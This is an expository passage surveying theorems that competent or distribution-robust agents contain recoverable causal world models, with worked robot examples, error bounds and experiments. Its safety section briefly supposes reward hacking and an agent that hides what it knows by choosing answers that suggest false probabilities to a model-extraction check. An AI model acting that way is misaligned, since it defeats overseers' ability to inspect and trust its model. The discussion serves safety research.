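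In the simulations, the procedure still works when agents are fairly far from optimal. But the environments were about as small as possible, and the agents were constructed to meet the regret limit rather than trained to. Training such an agent is likely to be the hard part.

### Why a causal model is also enough

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An agent that has the true causal network, including all common causes, can calculate the expected reward of each decision under any intervention on the network, not only local ones, and pick the best. This holds for any reward that depends on the network's variables. If the probabilities in the network are slightly wrong, the agent's regret grows in proportion to the error. Suppose the robot believes that a forced visit puts the charger in the hall with probability 0.85 when the true probability is 0.9. It then switches to the study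 at w = 0.41 instead of 0.44, and its regret is never more than about 0.06.

Because the converse covers any reward, a model recovered from an agent with one goal can also be used to work out how to pursue others. Suppose a second robot has the gamble task from the section on the good regulator theorem, in which looking in the hall is worthwhile only if the probability that the charger is there is above 0.75. The network recovered from the first robot is enough to work out that the second should search after a forced visit and call for help when the cleaner is locked out. Richens and Everitt suggest that this might help explain how narrow training can produce general competence, since an agent trained for one reward in many environments would have to acquire the information needed for every other reward that depends on the same variables. The next section covers later work in which Richens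 varied the goals instead of the environment.

The converse assumes that the agent knows the shift. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how an agent could plan without this knowledge. A *POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process) is a controlled Markov process with rewards in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The planner represents each possible shift as an intervention on a causal model, and keeps a joint belief about the hidden state and which shift has occurred. For a limited number of steps, the best achievable value has the same mathematical form as in an ordinary POMDP, so a standard family of planning methods still applies.

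### Actions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to agents whose actions change the environment, because they thought that excluding this case mainly simplified the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved such an extension for optimal agents in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. *Mediation* means that a decision influences the reward through something else in the environment.

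An earlier workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the example of an AI system that controls a garden sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The system knows the month, and its reward depends on whether the grass is wet and whether it used water.

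Their algorithm uses the same switching points. In their worked example, the agent's decision influences a variable B, B influences a variable A, and the agent scores a point if its decision matches A. The outsider mixes two interventions, one that forces B to 0 and one that forces A to 1. The agent switches when the second has a weight of 2/7, so the probability that A is 0 when B is 0 is 0.7. The calculation is the same as for the robot and the cleaner, because forcing B cuts the link from the decision to B.

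The algorithm relies on strong assumptions. The agent must be optimal under every mixture of local interventions, and the outsider must know all the variables and the reward function. There must also be no decision that is best for every combination of the other variables that enter the reward, which in mediated tasks is a stronger condition than the one Richens and Everitt use. Finally, the outsider must know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and the probabilities involved. In the sprinkler example, the outsider must know how likely the grass is to be wet with and without the sprinkler, and the algorithm then recovers the probabilities of the weather. So in the single-decision case, the outsider must supply the direct effects of the agent's actions, which are the part of a world model that matters most for planning.

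This limitation is less severe for decisions that unfold over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan place two consecutive time steps in one network and treat the earlier action as an ordinary variable that an outsider can force. The agent's choice at the later step then reveals what the earlier action did. In the two-state world of the first section, an outsider could force a blindfolded robot to follow the light from the hall, then ask it to bet on where it is. If the outsider mixes this with placing the robot in the hall, the robot stops betting on the charger when the second option has a weight of 3/8, which lets the outsider calculate the 0.8 in the transition function. The method still requires a reward that depends directly on the current action, and it assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. On a farm in the rainy season, for example, the ground is already saturated,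 so the outsider would wrongly conclude that irrigation has no effect on the soil in the dry season either.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the algorithm to several agents in one environment. If one of them is optimal under every shift, the outsider can treat the others' policies as fixed parts of the environment and recover the whole network from that one agent. The outsider can then calculate the best policy for each of the others.

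The workshop paper demonstrates the algorithm on small examples worked out by hand, without simulations like those of Richens and Everitt. It covers only optimal agents, though Ceriscioli and Mohan were working on agents with limited regret. An optimal agent gives exact switching points, and Ceriscioli and Mohan do not show how much small mistakes would distort the recovered network in mediated tasks.

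### How many shifts the agent has to survive

These theorems assume that the agent is robust to all mixtures of local interventions on all relevant variables. Richens and Everitt list this as a limitation, but say that part of the causal model should still be recoverable from an agent that is robust to fewer interventions.

The robot illustrates what this part might look like. Suppose it copes with any change to the cleaner's schedule, but nobody ever moves the charger directly. The outsider can only mix a forced visit with a locked door, and the robot switches from searching the hall to searching the study when the locked door has a weight of 4/7. This gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. The true values of 0.9 and 0.2 satisfy it, but so do 0.7 and 0.35. The outsider can still tell that the cleaner affects the charger, because the robot searches the hall after a forced visit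 and the study after a locked door. In this case, narrower robustness is enough to learn the direction of causation but not the probabilities.

Because the test is demanding, the theorem implies only that an agent without a good causal model must fail under some shift. That shift may be rare and the failure small. The robot that believes 0.85 instead of 0.9 goes wrong in that series only when w is between 0.41 and 0.44. A developer could deploy it for years without it encountering such a mixture.

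The conclusion may seem built into the test, since the agent's answers cover every intervention. Richens and Everitt discuss a related worry about circularity. Earlier work on *transportability*, the study of when causal knowledge carries over from one setting to another, had determined what an agent must know if all its assumptions take the form of a causal graph. But neural networks also use many other regularities, which might have been enough for good performance without any causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt make no assumption about how the agent arrives at its policy, so their theorem rules out that possibility for agents that pass the whole test.

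The theorem also covers agents that learn from scratch after each shift. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who prescribes pain relief for patients with two diseases that nobody can observe directly. After a new treatment cures one of the diseases, the doctor could try prescriptions at random, watch the symptoms and settle on a new policy. An outsider could recover the causal network from the policies the doctor adopts after many such changes, even if the doctor knew nothing about the diseases beforehand and learned each policy from fresh data. The claim that an agent carries a causal model from one environment to the next therefore holds only if the agent adapts without retraining, which is the case Richens and Everitt emphasise.

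For agents that do not retrain, the theorem also limits what training can achieve. The building's records fit two causal explanations, and the right response to a locked door depends on which is true. No learning method can tell which from the records without further assumptions, so none can guarantee robustness. Richens and Everitt point out that results on when causes can be identified from data are therefore also results on when a learner can adapt. They caution that training in many environments rewards an agent for acquiring a causal model, but the agent cannot acquire one that its data do not determine.

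### The cost of asking

In the proofs, the outsider consults an *oracle*, an idealised source of the agent's exact policy for any shift, as many times as the outsider likes. In practice, the outsider has to query a real agent, and each query takes time. With 1,000 random values of w, the recovered value of the robot's 0.9 is typically off by about 0.025. This is acceptable for one probability, but the number of probabilities grows quickly with the number of variables. Ceriscioli and Mohan calculate that the number of queries grows roughly as n² × bⁿ × N in the worst case, with no prior knowledge of the graph, where n is the number of variables, b is the number of values each can take, and N is the number of samples per switching point. For 20 yes-or-no variables and 1,000 samples, that is about 400 billion queries.

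Richens and Everitt hope people will extract readable causal models from capable systems that nobody fully understands, such as AI controllers for fusion plasmas. Their proof shows the information is available in principle, if the controller is robust enough. They leave developing efficient methods to future work.

An agent may also choose at random, so a single query returns one action sampled from its policy, not the probabilities behind it. Levine lists this problem as MAIS-02 among open questions for mathematicians. The setting is a causal influence diagram, which is a causal network with decision and reward nodes, in which every variable has two values and the reward is known. The agent's regret is at most δ under every local intervention, including those that hide observations. The task is to prove "how many experiments determine the graph and the conditional probability tables" to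 within a chosen error η, and how this number depends on δ. Levine suggests starting with two variables and measuring how the procedure degrades when the outsider has to estimate the switching points from samples.

The robot example shows why δ and η are linked. If the robot's regret may be as large as 0.1 and it switches at exactly 4/9, the true probability could be anything from 0.81 to 0.99, and more queries of the same kind will not narrow that range. Any answer to MAIS-02 therefore has to separate the error that more queries can remove from the error that the agent's mistakes make permanent. Richens and Everitt partly tested the two-variable case in simulations that estimated switching points from samples, but they plotted the errors against regret, not against the number of queries.

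Levine regards interventions on an agent's inputs, or on the values computed inside its network, as harder problems that lie beyond this one.

### Whose variables the model uses

Both sets of theorems start from a list of variables that the outsider supplies. In the robot example, someone has already chosen to describe the building by the cleaner's visits and the charger's position. Richens and Everitt reply that a suitable list always exists, because every statistical association has some underlying causal structure. They also stress that the agent needs no prior knowledge of the network and may observe only some of the variables, or none.

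This establishes that there is a list, but not that the outsider has it. An outsider who did not know about the cleaner could not ask about an intervention on the cleaner. The robot must also understand each announced shift, so it and the outsider need at least a shared vocabulary for describing changes. That is easy to arrange in a building with two variables. But nobody has written down the variables in a language model's environment, and the theorems don't include a method for finding them.

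Levine asks whose variables an outsider would use to express a model extracted from a capable agent. Two agents might predict the same events equally well while dividing the world into different concepts, and a person might be unable to translate one set into the other. As a first answer, Levine cites work by Wentworth and David Lorell on *natural latents*. This work gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must be translatable into each other, and the result still applies when the conditions hold only approximately.

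## Agents that can pursue many goals

The robot in the last section had one goal, finding its charger, and faced many changes to its building. In 2025 Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, kept the environment fixed and varied the goal instead. Their paper, *General agents need world models* (later retitled *General agents contain world models*), proves that if an agent does well enough at enough goals in one environment, an outsider can approximate every transition probability from the agent's choices alone.

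### Sequences of sub-goals

The environment must meet the same three conditions as the two-state hall and offer at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and never acts at random, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

A *simple goal*, such as "be at the charger on the next step", consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and a time for reaching one of them (now, the next step, or eventually). A *sequence* is a list of simple goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its length is the goal's depth. A *composite goal* joins several sequences with "or", so the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

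Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either try to repair a broken machine, through a series of operations that must each work, or find an engineer and report the fault. It should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult, but it may do better to attempt the repair if engineers are hard to find. So if a robot usually makes the right choice, we can learn something from its choices about how likely each plan is to work.

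The theorem allows for suboptimal agents. Given two parameters, δ and n, it requires that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance available. If the best possible policy would deal with the broken machine 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's training or architecture, or about whether its preferences are consistent.

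### Ten tries at the charger

In the two-state world, a robot that follows the wall from the charger has a 0.3 chance of still being at the charger one step later. Suppose an outsider wants to recover this number. In each *try*, the robot goes to the charger and follows the wall for one step. The try is a success if the robot is still at the charger.

The robot starts in the hall, and the outsider gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can follow the light on its first step and then succeed in at most k of ten tries, or follow the wall on its first step and then succeed in more than k. The first step only commits the robot to one of these alternatives and doesn't affect the tries.

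| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Wall |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Wall |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Wall |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Light |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Light |

The outsider raises k from 0 and looks only at the robot's first step each time, so the robot never has to make the tries. An optimal robot switches from the wall to the light at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives an estimate of 0.3. This estimate matches the true value only by luck, because the robot would also switch at 3 if the true value were anywhere between about 0.26 and 0.36. Richens and colleagues use this estimate to prove their general bound, but their published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k before dividing, which gives 0.25 here.

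This goal has a depth of 21, one for the first step and two for each of the ten tries. Its "or" joins 1,024 sequences, one for each possible order of successes and failures.

Much of the proof shows that the table's probabilities are the best the robot can achieve, whatever the rest of the environment is like. Richens and colleagues imagine giving the robot an extra action that immediately returns it to the charger from anywhere. This can't make the best policy worse, and it leaves only the outcomes of the tries uncertain. They then show that the robot can do equally well without the extra action, because it can get from any state to any other and has unlimited time to return to the charger. The calculation therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the environment and has only one unknown probability.

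### How large the error can be

A robot that makes mistakes may switch at the wrong value of k, but only if the two alternatives have close enough chances of success. Choosing "at most 2" would give it a 0.38 chance of success instead of 0.62, a proportional regret of 0.38. This is more than δ = 0.1 allows, so a robot with that δ also switches at 3. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

In general, at the switching value the chance of at most k successes and the chance of at least k successes must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). A standard inequality about the tails of distributions, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's, then implies that k is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average number of successes. For m tries the standard deviation is √(mP(1 − P)), where P is the true probability. Dividing by m and writing the depth as n = 2m + 1 gives the bound in the theorem:

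|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P̂ is the outsider's estimate. For P = 0.3, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.42/90), or about 0.07. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the robot would have to be competent at goals with about 4,700 ordered sub-goals.

The bound shrinks as n grows for any δ below 1. Suppose a robot's chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible on goals with 1,000 tries. Its switching value must still lie between about 281 and 319, so the estimate is off by no more than 0.02. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with long-horizon goals needs an accurate model even if it usually fails.

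It isn't clear that such agents exist. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any deterministic agent that is not optimal and acts only on its current state and its goal will exceed every regret limit below 1 at some depth. But an agent like this has no memory of its progress, which makes some goals impossible for it. If its goal is to follow the light from the charger and later follow the wall from the charger, it can never succeed, because it always does the same thing at the charger. The result leaves open whether an imperfect agent with a memory could stay within a fixed limit at every depth.

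The bound is also weak for rare events. With 50 tries, even an optimal robot prefers "no successes" to "at least one" whenever the true probability is below about 0.014. The outsider then estimates the probability as zero and can't distinguish an event that happens once in a hundred steps from one that never happens. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited depth or some regret need not learn such transitions. By contrast, the procedure identifies without error transitions that are impossible or certain, since no agent with δ below 1 can choose an alternative with no chance of success.

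### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Even if a myopic agent is optimal for every such goal, its choices do not bound any single transition probability.

In the hall, a myopic robot follows the light when its goal is to be at the charger next, and the wall when its goal is to be in the hall next. This policy is optimal for the true probabilities of reaching the charger, which are 0.8 by following the light and 0.5 by following the wall. It would also be optimal if both actions led to the charger with probability 0.1, or both with probability 0.95, because any choice is optimal when the actions have the same effect. The proof applies this construction to every state at once.

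The theorem concerns each probability individually. The robot's choices show that the light is at least as likely as the wall to lead to the charger, which excludes many pairs of values, but they don't show how large either probability is.

The robot in the last section also made a single decision, yet it revealed exact probabilities because the manager's mixtures had known weights. Repeated tries serve the same purpose here, because the possible numbers of successes in ten tries form a scale with eleven steps. A one-step agent would reveal just as much if its goals included bets with known odds, so short-sightedness itself isn't the obstacle for myopic agents.

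### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions.

In a simpler method, the outsider offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the robot at the charger, ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. One success has a probability of 0.3, two in a row 0.09 and three in a row 0.027. An optimal robot therefore chooses one or two successes over the ten failures, but switches to the failures when the run of successes reaches three. Solving P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10, where 2.5 is halfway between two and three, gives an estimate of 0.28 for the probability of success. This method has weaker guarantees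 than the one in the proof, but the goals are much simpler.

Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case regret was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the environment fairly well, as these average errors show.

| Greatest goal depth in the questions | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
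| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Richens and colleagues also measured how deep the goals could be before an agent's average regret passed 0.04. The error in the world model recovered from the agent fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, the same rate as in the theorem. This suggests that low average regret is often enough to recover an accurate world model. Nayebi and others have since proved results under weaker conditions of this kind.

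However, the agents in this test were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its own experience and chose the best action according to those estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the outsider can read out a model built into an agent, but it can't show that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

The table also suggests that the outsider's remaining error came mostly from the agents' own mistakes. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, which matches the outsider's error. Deeper questions stopped helping because the agent's own estimates were no more accurate than that.

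Richens and colleagues similarly argue on theoretical grounds that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is true, the same procedure returns the model. The procedure could therefore expose false beliefs, but the argument assumes that the agent has a model.

### From "need" to "contain"

The two titles suggest different claims. An agent that *needs* a world model presumably relies on it, while a policy can *contain* one merely in the sense that an outsider can decode it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only the second, weaker claim, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Their conference poster used the less careful slogan "Agents = World models".

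Suppose someone who knows the hall's four probabilities writes a 40-entry list for a robot, giving the correct first step for each probability and each k from 0 to 9. If the robot looks up its first step and then repeats the tries, it would answer all the outsider's questions correctly, and the outsider would recover the four probabilities as accurately as from an optimal planner.

The robot would need far more entries to count as competent at every goal up to depth 21. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical list could be complete. But the proof uses only the questions about k, and the answers to those fit on an index card. A complete list, if one could exist, would also satisfy the theorem. Whoever wrote either list would have to know the probabilities, but the robot wouldn't have to calculate anything.

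The same example limits a claim about new abilities. Richens and colleagues observe that a small set of simple goals is enough to determine the whole transition function, and that this function is enough to work out a good policy for any goal in that environment. They offer this as a possible explanation of how large AI models come to do things they weren't trained to do. The robot with 40 answers has the information, in the outsider's sense, but it can't answer a 41st question. Working out a new policy from that information takes some form of planning, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent can do this.

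Richens and colleagues add that a neural network must encode the world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations across all the goals. But to answer the question about k = 2, the network needs only enough information to choose the wall, so a probe applied at that point might not find the 0.3.

They also question the usual method of showing that a network uses a model, in which experimenters alter an internal representation and check whether the behaviour changes to match. They think that requiring consistent behaviour under such interventions comes close to assuming a causal world model, which risks circular reasoning. The worry is justified if experimenters assume the consistency, but they normally test for it, and a network can fail the test, as the final layers of the counting network in the first section did.

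The theorem rules out some trivial cases. The permanently closed valve satisfied the good regulator theorem, but a robot that always takes the same first step fails here, because the wall is the right choice for small k and the light is the right choice for large k. Richens and colleagues also contrast their result with *representation theorems*, which show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs and desires. An observer may be able to assign beliefs even to a policy that acts at random. Their procedure recovers the environment's actual probabilities, so a competent agent's answers must be accurate as well as consistent with one another.

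### What the goals already demand

The hard part of the test is mostly judging whether a count of successes is more likely to fall above or below some number. Harwood and colleagues say that competence at these goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities, and that the class of goals is unnatural. Nobody asks a cleaning robot, for example, to succeed at most twice in ten tries. On this view the theorem has the same weakness as Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, whose assumption of varied tasks was already close to its conclusion.

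Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that the particular goals don't matter much. The runs of successes and failures in their experiment work too, and they expect that many other sets of tasks would. Their maintenance robot example supports this to some extent, because choosing between a risky repair and a search for help is an ordinary problem that depends on comparing probabilities. But ordinary tasks rarely come in a graded series that narrows down a single probability. An agent that handles them well would reveal many comparisons between plans, but these might leave a wide range of possible values for each probability.

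### Whether there is a model-free path

A *model-free* method trains a policy directly from experience, without a separate component that predicts what actions will do. A *model-based* method trains such a component and plans with it. Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model belongs to the model-free tradition, and Richens and colleagues accept that recent systems seem to support it. Their examples of capable model-free agents include RT-2 and PaLM-E, two robot-control systems built on language models.

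They argue that, because the theorem shows no agent can handle a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model, model-free methods lose one of their main attractions and developers might as well build the model explicitly. An explicit model also has other benefits, such as needing less experience and being easier to inspect.

The theorem undermines the hope that an agent could be competent at all these goals without its policy reflecting how the environment works. If model-free training produced a sufficiently competent agent, the theorem would imply that the agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities, but it doesn't show that such training fails. It also doesn't address how hard this information is to learn. It might be easier for a network to acquire the information gradually, as part of a policy, than to learn an accurate simulator and plan with it. Zhu notes that the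 distinction between these approaches is now less clear anyway, because some recent systems predict the world and generate actions jointly.

It follows more directly that if nobody can learn an accurate model of some domain, nobody can train an agent that is reliably competent at the theorem's long goals there. Richens and colleagues conclude that in such domains an agent would have to keep learning after deployment, at a speed limited by how fast the world responds. This applies only to goals whose best policy depends on the unknown probabilities. For example, an agent doesn't need to predict the pressure in a pipe to stop the flow by closing a valve.

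### Extracting a model for safety

Several proposals for safe AI rely on an accurate model of the world, so that people or software can check an agent's plans before it carries them out. But capable agents may work in domains that people can't yet model. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, where the researchers expect more trouble from *reward hacking*. This happens when an agent earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

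But the outsider first has to know that the agent is competent. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent is not competent at a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. The outsider therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the extracted model is true. Lu and colleagues propose a way to certify individual transitions, but it requires the true probability of each one, or a good independent estimate of it. That requirement is reasonable in a simulator or a well-studied testbed, but in a domain that nobody understands, those probabilities are what the outsider was hoping to learn.

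The agent must also pursue whatever goal the outsider gives it. A system with a reason to hide what it knew could choose its first steps to suggest false probabilities. The regret limit would then not hold for those goals, and the theorem would not guarantee that the inferred probabilities were accurate. This is a serious gap for safety, because the systems that most need checking might not cooperate.

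The bound is also loose for rare events, and a plan may be dangerous because of something that happens once in a thousand steps. For P = 0.001, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability.

The number of questions is modest for small environments. The experiment's environment has 2,000 transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that halving the range of k each time would take far fewer questions than raising k one step at a time. With 50 tries, the outsider would need about six questions per probability, or 12,000 in all. But a building described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and therefore about a trillion pairs of states for each action. Someone also has to supply the list of states, as with the variables in the last section, because the questions refer to them.

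### New goals and new environments

Richens and colleagues also compare this theorem with Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem about distribution shifts. They argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

If the robot's actions affect neither the cleaner nor the charger in the earlier example, the transition function gives the same four probabilities for every morning: 0.45 for a visit with the charger in the hall, 0.05 for a visit with the charger in the study, 0.10 for no visit with the charger in the hall, and 0.40 for no visit with the charger in the study. A robot that knows these numbers and the effects of its own movements can plan for any goal in the theorem's class. It doesn't need to know whether the cleaner or the caretaker moves the charger, because the numbers are the same either way.

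Suppose the manager now locks the cleaner out. To cope with this change, a robot must know which explanation is true, though it could pursue every goal in the unchanged building without knowing. Richens and colleagues suggest that this hints at a hierarchy, in which different kinds of competence require different amounts of causal knowledge.

"Strictly more" needs qualifying because the two theorems cover different tasks. The 2024 theorem covers only unmediated tasks, so an agent can meet its conditions without knowing what its actions do to the world. The 2025 theorem is largely about that knowledge. The comparison therefore holds only for knowledge of how variables affect one another at a given moment.

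The gap also depends on what the agent can do. If the robot could lock the door, the transition function would have to include the result of locking it, and an outsider could recover that result from the robot's choices in the usual way. Competence at many goals therefore requires an agent to know the effects of changes it can make, but not of changes that only others can make.

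## Randomised agents, hidden states and narrower competence

The many-goals theorem covers agents that never act at random, see the whole state of their environment, and stay within one regret limit on every goal up to some depth. Few real systems meet these conditions. Four papers from 2026 drop one or more of them. In most cases an outsider can still recover transition probabilities, but each change reduces accuracy or requires a new assumption. One paper also draws a conclusion about the agent's memory.

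### An agent that tosses a coin

Many trained agents act partly at random, often because this makes the training calculations simpler. Randomness could also hide what an agent knows. In the ten-try test, the robot's first step commits it either to "at most k successes" (the light) or to "more than k" (the wall). Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its first step and then carries out the tries properly. The chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, so the robot succeeds exactly half the time, whatever k is. No policy can succeed with probability above 1, so the robot always gets at least half the best possible score, and its proportional regret never exceeds 0.5. Yet it tosses the same coin for every k and every true probability, so the outsider learns nothing from its choices.

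Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities can be recovered from any randomising agent that does better than this, meaning one with a regret limit δ below 1/2 on all goals of the required depth. The coin example shows most of the reason. Let F be the chance of the better alternative. An agent that chooses it no more than half the time succeeds at most half the time, but the regret limit requires a success rate of at least (1 − δ)F. Both can be true only if F is at most 1/(2(1 − δ)). When F is higher, the agent must choose the better alternative more than half the time.

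| Regret limit δ | The robot must lean the right way when F exceeds | Value of k at which it may first favour the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Any |

The outsider looks for the k at which the balance tips from the wall to the light. With n tries, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

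For P = 0.3, 50 tries and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. For δ = 0.4 the figures are 0.17 and 0.08. As δ approaches 1/2, L grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. The outsider also has to ask each question many times, because a single answer from a randomising agent doesn't show which answer it is more likely to give.

Cifuentes finds it natural that randomising agents reveal less, and compares them to tests for prime numbers. A fast randomised test relies on elementary facts about remainders, while an efficient test without randomness needs deeper theory. But Cifuentes acknowledges that the limit of 1/2 arises because each question is designed with two alternatives. If a goal had ten alternatives, one of them nearly certain to work, an agent that chose at random would get only about a tenth of the best score. Such questions might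 therefore work on less competent agents.

### Two alternatives instead of a thousand

Each goal in the ten-try test joins 1,024 sequences with "or". Cifuentes calls this number the *width* of a goal and proves that, for agents that don't randomise, goals of width two are enough for the estimate. The agent is asked to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

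If a robot prefers r successes in a row to ten failures in a row, then P^r ≥ (1 − P)^10, so log(1 − P)/log P is at least r/10. The optimal robot at the charger accepted two successes and refused three, so this ratio lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and P lies between 0.245 and 0.302. With a run of 100 failures, the robot accepts 29 successes and refuses 30, which narrows the range for P to between 0.297 and 0.302.

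This method also tolerates mistakes better than the counting test. Each extra success multiplies the chance of the run by 0.3, so a robot with a regret limit of 0.1 can choose wrongly for at most one value of r. In the counting test with many tries, raising k by one near the middle barely changes the two chances, so the robot can choose wrongly for many values of k.

The drawback is that the goals become extremely unlikely to be met. The chance of 100 failures in a row is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the chance of 29 successes is of a similar size. Under proportional regret, a wrong choice between two such alternatives counts as much as a wrong choice between two likely ones. An agent could never learn to make these choices by trial and error, so it would have to calculate. Cifuentes has reduced the number of goals that an agent must be good at from doubly to singly exponential in the depth, but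 the remaining goals are no closer to ordinary tasks. The proof doesn't cover agents that randomise.

### Competence on average

All these results assume a limit on the agent's regret on its worst goal. Nayebi's recovery theorem requires only low average regret over the counting questions, with equal weight on every combination of state, action, next state and k. It also allows the agent to randomise.

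For each transition, the outsider adds up the probabilities with which the agent chooses "more than k" over all values of k, subtracts 1/2 and divides by the number of tries n. If the average proportional regret is δ̄, the average error of these estimates is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + O(1/n),

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The last term stands for something that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. We can choose γ to be any number between 0 and 1/2. It sets the standard for a clear question, which is one where the better alternative has a chance of at least 1/2 + γ. On a clear question, always choosing the wrong alternative costs at least c in regret, so an agent with low average regret rarely does so. This gives the second term. On the other questions, the agent might do anything, but at most about t√n values of k are this close to a toss-up, which gives the first term.

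With γ = 0.25, c is 0.67 and t is 1.73. For 1,000 tries and an average regret of 0.02, the bound is 0.055 + 0.030 = 0.085, plus a few thousandths. With 100,000 tries the first term falls to 0.005, but the second stays at 0.030. A larger γ helps a little, but c is always below 1, so the bound never falls below the average regret. The worst-case theorem has no such floor. An agent with low average regret may be very wrong about a few transitions, and deeper goals don't reveal this because they don't change the average.

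Averaging also makes the test easy to pass in a large environment. With 100 states, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.01. A robot that always chooses "at most k" is wrong only when k is below the typical number of successes. This happens in about 1% of questions, so its average regret is about 0.01 or less. The outsider would estimate every transition probability as zero and be off by only 0.01 on average. The theorem still holds for this robot, but the recovered model contains no information about where its actions lead. An average regret of 0.01 is therefore good evidence of a world model in the two-state hall but no evidence of one in a building with 100 states.

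Nayebi also asks what kind of causal knowledge the recovered transition probabilities provide. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, they predict what will happen when the agent acts, but they don't determine what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the robot followed the wall from the hall and failed to reach the charger. If the same chance factors decide both routes, so that the light route works whenever the wall route does, the light route would have worked with probability 0.6. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the probability is 0.8. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases.

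### A blindfolded robot

Cifuentes's bound for randomising agents also holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. If a blindfolded robot moves at random for long enough, it will reach the charger and follow the wall from there as often as the test requires, even though it can't tell when it has done so. Moving at random therefore works as well as navigating, and the robot's only real decision is its first step, which depends only on the unknown probability. Cifuentes needed the result about randomness first, because in some environments a blindfolded robot with a fixed rule would repeat one action for ever and never reach the charger.

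The theorem depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. A robot can be competent at such goals only if it knows the odds of events it can't see. If the goals referred to observations instead, a robot to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about its world. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an outsider could recover in that case. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, because wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

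Nayebi states the goals in terms of observations. A *test* is a sequence of actions with a set of results, such as "follow the light once and then see the charger". The agent bets on whether one of those results will occur, then carries out the actions. An agent with low average regret must usually bet on the more likely side when the odds aren't close to even.

Bets of this kind show which side is likelier but not by how much. In Nayebi's example, an agent is about to see either an endless run of 0s or an endless run of 1s. If the 0s have probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another, the best bet on every possible test is the same in both, so we can't distinguish the two environments even from a perfect agent's bets.

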